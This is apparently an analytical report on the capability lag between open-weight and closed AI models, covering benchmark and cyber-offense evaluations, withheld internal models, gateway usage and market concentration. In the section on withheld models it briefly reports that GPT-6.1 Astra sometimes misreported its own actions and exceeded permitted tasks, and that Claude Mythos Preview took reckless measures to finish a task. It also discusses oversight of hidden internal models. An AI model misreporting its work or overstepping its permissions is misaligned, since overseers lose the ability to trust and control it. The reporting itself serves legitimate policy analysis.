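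CAISI estimates capability with the same kind of S-shaped curve as the ECI, but it fits the curve to single tasks rather than average benchmark scores and uses the same slope for every task. It gives each domain equal weight and rescales the results so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving. CAISI then draws trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models and measures the lag between them in months.

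The comparison is between countries, so it measures open against closed only because the leading Chinese models it tested have open weights.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its overall abilities were like those of GPT-5.2, which makes the lag about six months. The drop from eight months to six may not mean that open developers caught up, because CAISI had changed its tests. The GLM-5.2 results cover four domains instead of five and leave out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also did clearly worse on this test than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding.

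An open model can lag much further in some subjects than in others. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it scored 93 per cent on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, slightly above GPT-5's 92. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40 per cent against GPT-5's 73.5. CAISI concluded that the model was still below GPT-5 and even Claude Opus 4 on software and hacking tasks that require a long series of actions.

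In September 2026, Epoch AI reported on a benchmark that tests a less familiar skill, visual and spatial reasoning, using 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The leading score had risen from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months.

### Tests of hacking ability

More institutes have measured the lag in cybersecurity than in any other field, partly because governments want to know how long defenders have before attackers can download models that hack as well as today's best. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways.

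The first test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with ten years or more in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, rates DeepSeek V4-Pro slightly lower on the same results, placing it somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would allow a lag of up to eight months (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

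AISI's second test used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but is too short for DeepSeek V4-Pro on this test.

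The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI rented the open models from other companies, so it may have paid different amounts.

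AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The earlier lag of 6 to 10 months comes from internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. AISI has not published those results in detail, so outsiders can't check how similar the two measurements are.

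Other estimates are similar. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts to measure the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. It found open models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That task length has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so at any given time an open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

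Epoch AI built a cyber version of its index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. In October 2026, it reported that the best open-weight model on this index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) gave a more favorable account when Z.ai announced the model in August. That account is hard to reconcile with a lag of half a year, because the field has recently advanced a lot in that much time.

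In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. A backward-looking lag doesn't reflect such a jump at first. An open model that comes out in June and matches a closed model from February is four months behind, no matter how much better April's closed models were. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the April jump.

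The jump does appear in the score gap. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the best closed models. One test asked for exploits for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable models wrote exploits that let an attacker run any code, the worst outcome for a victim, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

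Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. The institutes gave no lag in months, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* offers a rough one. No publicly tested model had solved anything on its long hacking scenarios by the end of 2025. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Kimi K3, released in mid-July, now has too. On that single threshold, the lag is at most about six and a half months. However, a model that has succeeded once may still be far less reliable than its rivals.

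### The estimates side by side

| Type of test | Measured by | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index (ECI) | Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the strict rule |
| General index (Artificial Analysis) | yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2 | 2.2; 3.4 |
| Mostly public agentic tests | Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6; GLM-5.2 | 4.8; 6 |
| Nine public benchmarks | Ihle | Best available, May 2026 | 4 to 6 |
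| Eight private benchmarks | Ihle | Best available, May 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Five domains, some tests private | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Four domains, some tests private | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | Best available, September 2026 | About 7 |
| Cyber: narrow tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4; 5 |
| Cyber: simulated network | AISI | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | Just under 7; more than 7 |
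| Cyber: several benchmarks | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Cyber: length of task | Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Open models, early 2026 | 5.7 |
| Cyber index | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag in this table ranges from about two months to about eight. The model is the same each time, so the spread comes from the tests and from how people count the lag. The difference between 4 and 6 months on the ECI comes entirely from counting. Ihle's two figures use the same counting rule, so the gap between them reflects the choice of benchmarks. But privacy may not explain that whole gap, because the benchmarks also differ in subject. All three benchmarks Ihle classes as reasoning are private, and reasoning shows the longest lag of any category.

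The cleanest evidence of a difference between domains is CAISI's work on GLM-5.2, which used one method on one model and found it about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch's figures seem to show the reverse, with a longer lag on the cyber index than on the general one, but they cover different models at different times, and the cyber lag of 6 to 7 months is close to the strict general figure of 6. Within hacking, task length seems to matter more. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short exercises and almost seven months behind on the network attack, where it had to follow one plan through dozens of steps.

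## Capability that is never released to the public

Most of the estimates so far compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. But closed developers work with their newest models for weeks or months before releasing them, and they hold some back altogether. If a developer has a stronger model than any it sells, open-weight models are further behind the best existing AI than the published lag suggests. Faulty tests can make the published lag too long or too short, but leaving out unreleased models can only make it too short.

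Open-weight developers have unreleased models too. Moonshot, for example, was running Kimi K3 before it published the weights. That would matter in a comparison of developers' abilities, but the lag is about what anyone can download.

### Three ways to hold capability back

A developer can keep a whole model to itself. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (20 February 2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems. In May, OpenAI published a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) describes similar work with unreleased research models at other companies.

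Mathematicians can check such proofs, but they can't test the model that wrote them, and the developer chooses which results to publish. The ten advances came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra and cost less than $2,000 each. The independent developer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

A developer can withhold a model from the public and still give some outsiders access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, gives unusually exact dates. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. In tests, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release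 and on 7 April gave the model to selected partners, for cybersecurity work only. METR and Epoch AI tested it before that release, and Anthropic also gave it to government bodies to evaluate. The first group had about 50 partners, and Anthropic announced about 150 more on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

A developer can also release a model with its most dangerous abilities blocked. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Amazon's cloud business offered Fable 5 to all its customers but Mythos 5 only to those who already had Mythos Preview (AWS, 2026). The two models have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 adds classifiers, which are filters for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by distillation, and the development of frontier language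 models. When a classifier detects such a request in Anthropic's app, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

On benchmarks, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on most subjects, but it scores like Opus 4.8 on the blocked ones. The API refuses blocked requests by default, so a tester who doesn't switch on the fallback may record a failure on a task that the same weights could do.

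OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the unreleased model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that rating on 1 September. The rating means that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rollout began on 3 September with selected organisations, and paying users were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with more defenders to join later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published results on Astra's ability to write exploits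 come from the Daybreak Blue version, so the public can't reproduce them.

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, the model also did better than earlier ones on complex tasks without human help, and OpenAI intends to build later GPT-6 models on the same base. OpenAI therefore has a model that is in some ways stronger than anything it sells.

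| Model | How the developer held it back | Dates in 2026 | Outsiders who could examine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's First Proof model | Internal only | Proof attempts published 20 February | None named; anyone could check the proofs |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal, then selected partners | Staff from 24 February; partners from 7 April; more partners from 2 June | METR, Epoch AI and government bodies; later the partners |
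| OpenAI's unit-distance model | Internal only | Disproof published in May | None named; anyone could check the disproof |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected partners | 9 June | METR and the UK AI Security Institute; the partners |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public, with some abilities blocked | 9 June | Anyone, except for the blocked abilities |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal, then public with hacking abilities restricted | Internal version in use by 1 August; selected organisations from 3 September, then paying users | Outside safety testers; later its users; a small group for advanced cybersecurity work |
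| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal only, after a cancelled release | Shelved 28 September | None named |

Public access can also end. According to a notice by Anthropic, the US government used its export controls some time after 9 June to order a suspension of all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) reports that Anthropic had clearance to release Fable 5 again by 1 July.

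### How many months to add

The correction itself is a simple sum:

true lag = public lag + internal lead

The internal lead is the time between a developer having a level of capability and the public getting it. If an open-weight model matches a closed model released six months ago, and the closed model's developer had been using it for three months before release, that level of capability is nine months old. This calculation adds the internal lead for the older closed model, not for the developer's current unreleased models.

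Fable 5 was the first public model in the same class as Mythos Preview. The gap between Mythos Preview (24 February) and Fable 5 (9 June) was 105 days, or about three and a half months. If an open-weight model were to match Fable 5 on 9 December, the public lag, counted from Fable 5, would be 183 days. The true lag, counted from Mythos Preview, would be 288 days, or about nine and a half months.

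The table below adds the dated leads to Epoch AI's two estimates of the public lag. This correction seems necessary because no model that scores 150 or more in Epoch's May table is labeled "Unreleased". A hacking lag that AISI measures against Mythos Preview itself would not need the correction.

| Internal lead | Length | Added to 4 months | Added to 6 months (strict rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: from first staff use to Fable 5 | 105 days | 7.5 months | 9.5 months |
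| Mythos Preview: from release to partners to Fable 5 | 63 days | 6.1 months | 8.1 months |
| GPT-6 Astra: from 1 August to first release | At least 33 days | At least 5.1 months | At least 7.1 months |

These sums assume that the early internal version was already as good as the model the public later got. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, whose scores can't be compared with Epoch's because it includes unpublished benchmarks. On that scale, the best version of Mythos Preview scores 158.9 and Mythos 5 scores 161.3, with overlapping error ranges. But the version that staff used in February may have been weaker than either.

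They also assume that no other company released an equally good model in the meantime. This is doubtful for Mythos Preview, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and AISI found an unusually large jump in hacking ability in both models. If GPT-5.5 was as capable overall, Anthropic's internal lead was about two months at most.

The sum also assumes that the leads of 2026 are typical of the older models that open developers have matched so far. Kimi K2.6's strict lag starts with the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the sum should use Google's lead, not Anthropic's. There is some evidence that leads of several months are normal. In 2025, after an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, Willison quoted a statement from the company's side that people at frontier laboratories "usually know where frontier capabilities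 are months before anyone else". GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended, a lead that would add about seven months.

However, a company may have a stronger model that it has never mentioned, in which case the figure in every row would be too low. Fable 5 did not end Anthropic's lead in hacking and biology, because Opus 4.8 answers requests about those subjects instead.

Only two models have usable dates, so we can't be much more precise than adding one to three and a half months to Epoch's strict lag of six months, for a total of roughly seven to nine and a half. At the frontier's recent pace, three and a half months of progress is about 4 ECI points, which would widen the score gap from 8 points to about 12. The gap could be larger, since Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was above the company's earlier trend.

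### The argument over hidden internal use

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that the models inside companies are both the most dangerous and the hardest to see. New abilities in hacking or weapons design appear there first, while the public, policymakers and outside auditors know nothing about them. Developers also use these models to help build the next ones, so a flaw or sabotage could carry over into later models. The better a model gets at AI research, the less reason its developer has to sell it to rivals, and the article predicts that some important systems may never be released.

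Anthropic's February risk report covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, although the company's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview that month. The system card for Mythos Preview came out 42 days after they started. A post titled *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic describes using the model "quite broadly", often with less human supervision than earlier models had. In the same passage, Anthropic reports rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

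Fable 5's block on frontier AI development also fits the argument. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up developers who lack comparable safeguards. Whatever the motive, its own researchers can use Mythos 5 for this work, while researchers at other companies get an older model. The advantage was probably moderate at the time. In April, Anthropic reported that its technical staff estimated they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as with no AI, but the company estimated that its overall research progress sped up by less than a factor of two.

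The prediction that companies will keep their best models internal has held up less well so far. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public after three and a half months, and OpenAI released Astra about a month after first publishing results from it. Both companies said they delayed release because the model might be misused or act without permission. Outsiders can't verify their motives, but a company that only wanted to keep its research advantage would be unlikely to release the models so soon.

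Many people also think withholding a dangerous model is the responsible thing to do. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's reasoning that the software industry needed time to prepare. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so each flaw the partners fix before then leaves attackers one fewer to exploit. AI Frontiers similarly calls the period between internal use and release a possible "adaptation buffer".

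This is a good reason to keep a model from the public, but not from inspectors. Anthropic let outside testers examine Mythos Preview before its partners received it, and published its own risk report on a model that the public could not use. Withholding a model also does little to reduce the risks of using it inside the company, where someone could steal the weights or the model could damage internal systems. Those risks call for internal controls. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists several, including monitoring of everything the model does and an evaluation that can block internal use, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's account of how well they work.

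Even invited testers may not learn enough to judge a model's abilities confidently. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model was probably unable to fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident judgement would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

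Current arrangements also depend on the developer's choices. Anthropic says its safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so it could have chosen to release the model. AI Frontiers recommends that the US government require companies to disclose their most capable internal models and how they use them, and that CAISI begin its evaluations earlier in development. A company could comply with both measures without releasing anything to the public.

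## Who holds the usage, the spending and the computers

Closed models could lead every capability index and still lose most of the usage to cheaper open models. Something close to this happened in 2026 on two platforms that publish traffic figures. But on the one with recent spending figures, closed models still received more than 90% of spending in July.

The two platforms are OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway. Both are gateways, which let developers use hundreds of models from many companies through one account and switch between them with a small change to their code. The companies that run the gateways can count the tokens each model reads and writes, and they know what each model costs.

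### From a fifth of the tokens to about half

Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology tracked daily token use on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when the platform handled about 1 per cent of the world's spending on running AI models. Closed models accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the tokens and nearly 96 per cent of the revenue (Eastwood, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*).

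Nagle (2025) writes in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. The revenue shares fit this ratio. Closed models earned 96 per cent of the revenue from 80 per cent of the tokens, or 1.2 per cent of revenue for every 1 per cent of tokens, while open models earned 4 per cent from 20 per cent, or 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent. Eastwood quotes average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of about eight, so the two ratios presumably come from different ways of averaging.

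Nagle and Yue think many users are overpaying for closed models, by about $25 billion a year worldwide on their preferred estimate. On the benchmarks they used, open models averaged 89.6 per cent of closed models' performance and usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. Nagle suggests that customers stay with closed models because switching is costly, they trust established brands, or closed developers offer contractual assurances. Some may also not know how good the latest open models are. The performance data came from Artificial Analysis and from LM Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. But open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so some customers may be paying for abilities that this comparison doesn't capture.

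Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed much more data from the same platform in *State of AI*. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and they used records of more than 100 trillion tokens, without seeing the text itself. By late 2025, open-weight models had grown to about a third of tokens. Over the previous year, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13 per cent and other open-weight models 13.7 per cent, but the Chinese share had grown from as little as 1.2 per cent in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. They concluded that the market had reached an equilibrium, with open models at roughly 30 per cent.

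*OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, which compiles OpenRouter's daily figures for the ten largest developers, shows closed models leading open ones 60–40 in March 2026 and trailing 40–60 by mid-June. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund attributes more than half of OpenRouter's usage to Chinese open models alone. He also finds that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent as customers moved to cheaper models.

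Vercel's monthly reports cover spending as well as tokens. The figures below come from its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of tokens | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
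| April | 11% | Under 4% | Not stated | About 61% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | 32% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 29.8% | 65.1% |

Most of the growth up to June came from DeepSeek, whose share of tokens rose from less than 1 per cent in April to 22.6 per cent. This growth barely affected spending, because DeepSeek's cheapest model costs about a sixteenth of the gateway's average price. In July the open-weight share of spending more than doubled, and Vercel attributes the whole increase to the newest models from Z.ai and Moonshot. Customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as for DeepSeek's models. The shares in the table imply that closed models cost about ten times as much per token as open ones in June and about six times as much in July, which is the ratio Nagle and Yue found a year earlier.

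Vercel says customers decide how good a model they need and then look for the cheapest one at that level. The July figures mostly support this. Google's share of tokens fell from 24 to 10.7 per cent in a month, and DeepSeek gained most of what Google lost, largely in consumer products such as personal assistants. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than 80 per cent of the spending. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are a bigger threat to closed developers than DeepSeek is, because customers pay to use them for difficult work.

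The open-weight share of Vercel's tokens has probably grown since July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that it reached a record 62 per cent on 22 August and averaged about half over the latest two months. That average is hard to reconcile with July's 36 per cent unless the share stayed close to its record for most of August or the newer figures include more models. Vercel's monthly shares count only four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) and leave out models such as Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

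The most recent data, in Vercel's *AI model leaderboards*, runs to 13 November 2026 and ranks models by how many teams use them. Nine of the top ten are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The other, Jev, ranks first, with 19 per cent of teams using it, but has no developer listed. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which processed more tokens than any other model in July, isn't in the top ten. A fairly small number of heavy users may account for much of the open-weight token total, since only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June.

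### What the gateway figures leave out

A model's share of tokens can differ from its share of users or tasks. Kimi K3 uses about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, because Moonshot built it for long, autonomous tasks. If a developer switched from K2.5 to K3 and sent the same number of requests, Moonshot's token count from that developer would rise about twelvefold. Giveaways also raise the count. Dataconomy reports that free access to a MiniMax model through developer tools such as Cline added to its tokens on OpenRouter.

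Spending is harder to inflate, but Vercel values every request at the developer's list price rather than what the customer paid, so a large customer with a discount appears to spend more than it does. The daily rankings contain only percentages, as Vercel's *AI Gateway Leaderboards* explains, so outsiders can't use them to calculate what share of the world's AI spending passes through the gateway.

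Gateway customers are also unusual in choosing a service designed to make switching between models easy. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average. Nagle told Eastwood that OpenRouter attracts people more willing than most to use open models. A company that wants only Claude or ChatGPT can buy it directly from the developer, and the many people who use those products through an app don't appear in the gateway figures. Closed models therefore probably had more than 80 per cent of paid usage worldwide in 2025.

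Ramp's data on what its business customers pay for AI gives some idea of the market beyond the gateways. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 43.5 per cent of the market in July 2026 and OpenAI had 39.7 per cent. Only 6.1 per cent of the businesses that spent money on AI paid for platforms that offer open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. These percentages appear to count businesses rather than dollars, and one business can pay several suppliers. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

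Customers don't spend most of their money on the most capable closed models. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best model, accounted for 6 per cent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from the company and 11.4 per cent of what they spent on its models. Kharazian thinks businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. Fable 5's share was higher on Vercel's gateway, where it accounted for 13.2 per cent of all spending in July. That was about a fifth of the spending on Anthropic, the company with the largest share.

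None of these figures include companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. Thomson Reuters, for example, announced in August 2026 that it had built a model on top of Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, which it had previously used Claude to do. If it runs that model on its own machines, no gateway will record the tokens. Gateway figures could therefore understate the use of open-weight models, but they could also overstate it because gateway customers are unusually likely to prefer those models. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

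They matter less for spending, because self-hosted use brings the developer little or no money. Nolan, for example, cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek's revenue was $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about $121 million a year at that rate. Nagle and Yue used an estimate of more than $35 billion for everything customers paid to run AI models in 2025. DeepSeek's revenue is at most about a third of 1 per cent of that, although it had a quarter of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July.

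### Two measures of concentration

The open-weight share doesn't reveal how many firms control a market. Ten closed developers of equal size would compete more than one closed developer with a few small open rivals. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares, measures this:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up the squares of firms' market shares, which gives large firms much more weight than small ones. A firm with 60 per cent of the market contributes 3,600 points, while six firms with 10 per cent each contribute 600 in total. The HHI for Vercel's gateway in June 2026 depends heavily on whether shares are measured by spending or by tokens.

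| Company | Share of spending | Points | Share of tokens | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 61% | 3,721 | 32% | 1,024 |
| Google | Not stated | Included in estimate | 24% | 576 |
| DeepSeek | Under 4% | Under 16 | 22.6% | 511 |
| OpenAI | 16.1% | 259 | 10.3% | 106 |
| Whole gateway, estimated | 100% | 4,100 to 4,300 | 100% | 2,200 to 2,300 |

The totals are estimates because Vercel doesn't give every firm's share. It reports that the four largest American developers took 95 per cent of spending, which leaves about 18 per cent for the two besides Anthropic and OpenAI. That 18 per cent adds between 160 and 320 points to the total, depending on how the two firms split it.

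In July, open-weight models made usage less concentrated, but spending became more concentrated. The token HHI fell to somewhere between 1,800 and 2,000, because Google lost more than half its share and smaller developers gained. The spending HHI rose to at least 4,400, of which Anthropic alone contributed 4,238.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all the firms in a market. It is 0 if every firm has the same share and approaches 1 if a single firm among many has everything. To calculate it, take the difference in share between every possible pair of firms, average those differences, and divide by twice the average share. (Each pair counts in both orders, and each firm also counts once against itself.)

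The two measures can give very different impressions of the same market. If four firms have 25 per cent each, the HHI is 2,500 and the Gini coefficient is 0. If 96 tiny firms then join and take 4 per cent between them, leaving the original four with 24 per cent each, the HHI falls slightly, to about 2,304. The Gini coefficient jumps to 0.92, because most firms now have almost nothing. The HHI is more useful for judging whether a few developers dominate, because a high Gini coefficient may only mean that many hobbyists have published models that hardly anyone uses.

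### Has the market become less concentrated?

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates the HHI for companies that sell access to language models:

| Quarter | HHI | Du's label |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | Highly concentrated |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | Highly concentrated |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 | Highly concentrated |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 | Moderately concentrated |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | Moderately concentrated |

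The last two labels are out of date. Du puts the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500, which US competition authorities used until 2023. Their merger guidelines of December 2023 lowered it to 1,800, so by the current standard the market was highly concentrated throughout the period. Under the guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. If a firm with 10 per cent of the market bought one with 6 per cent, the HHI would rise by 120 points. Du argues that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action is less urgent. That argument is weaker under the current threshold, although the fall in the HHI is still large.

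The fall came mainly from OpenAI. Du estimates that its share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent, which reduced its contribution to the index from 4,225 points to 1,156. That loss of about 3,070 points is larger than the whole decline in the index, so the other firms' contribution rose. The four largest firms still had 81 per cent of the market at the end, compared with about 95 per cent at the beginning, so most of the share OpenAI lost went to a handful of other large developers.

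Even that conclusion depends on uncertain market shares, which Du estimated from other indicators because he had no data on how much each company sold. In those estimates, OpenAI is the largest firm in early 2026. On Vercel's gateway a few months later, Anthropic received almost four times as much spending as OpenAI, and the HHI for spending was close to Du's estimate for 2023. Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, who tend to favour Anthropic's coding models, so their spending probably overstates Anthropic's position. Du's index could still be too low if the indicators behind it reflect usage more than revenue. The safest reading is that a few firms dominate on every available measure, but which firm leads depends on the measure.

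### Downloads of open-weight models

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, records how often people download them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face, which let the team use its internal records.

Raw download counts are a poor measure of how much people use a model. Many downloads come from automated software, such as a testing program that fetches the same small model every time it runs. The researchers counted at most one download of a model per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. For most comparisons, they also counted only downloads of models less than a year old, since automated programs often keep fetching old models long after people have stopped using them.

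In 2021 the HHI for downloads was between about 3,000 and 6,000, depending on whether it was calculated by developer or by country. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022. Their share fell sharply after the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared and thousands of volunteers began to publish their own versions. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from 20 per cent to more than half.

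Concentration began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had 14 per cent of downloads of models created in the previous year, and China's share (17.1 per cent) passed that of the United States (15.8 per cent). Another 22 per cent went to groups such as lmstudio-community, which mostly repackage other developers' models so that they run on smaller computers. Crediting those downloads to the original developers would make the market look more concentrated.

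*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) finds much higher concentration. It tracks about 1,500 language models from the main developers, which had 2.04 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. Qwen had 942 million of them and Meta's Llama had 476 million. Those two families alone contribute about 2,700 points to the HHI, so open-weight language models are highly concentrated on this measure even without counting the remaining developers.

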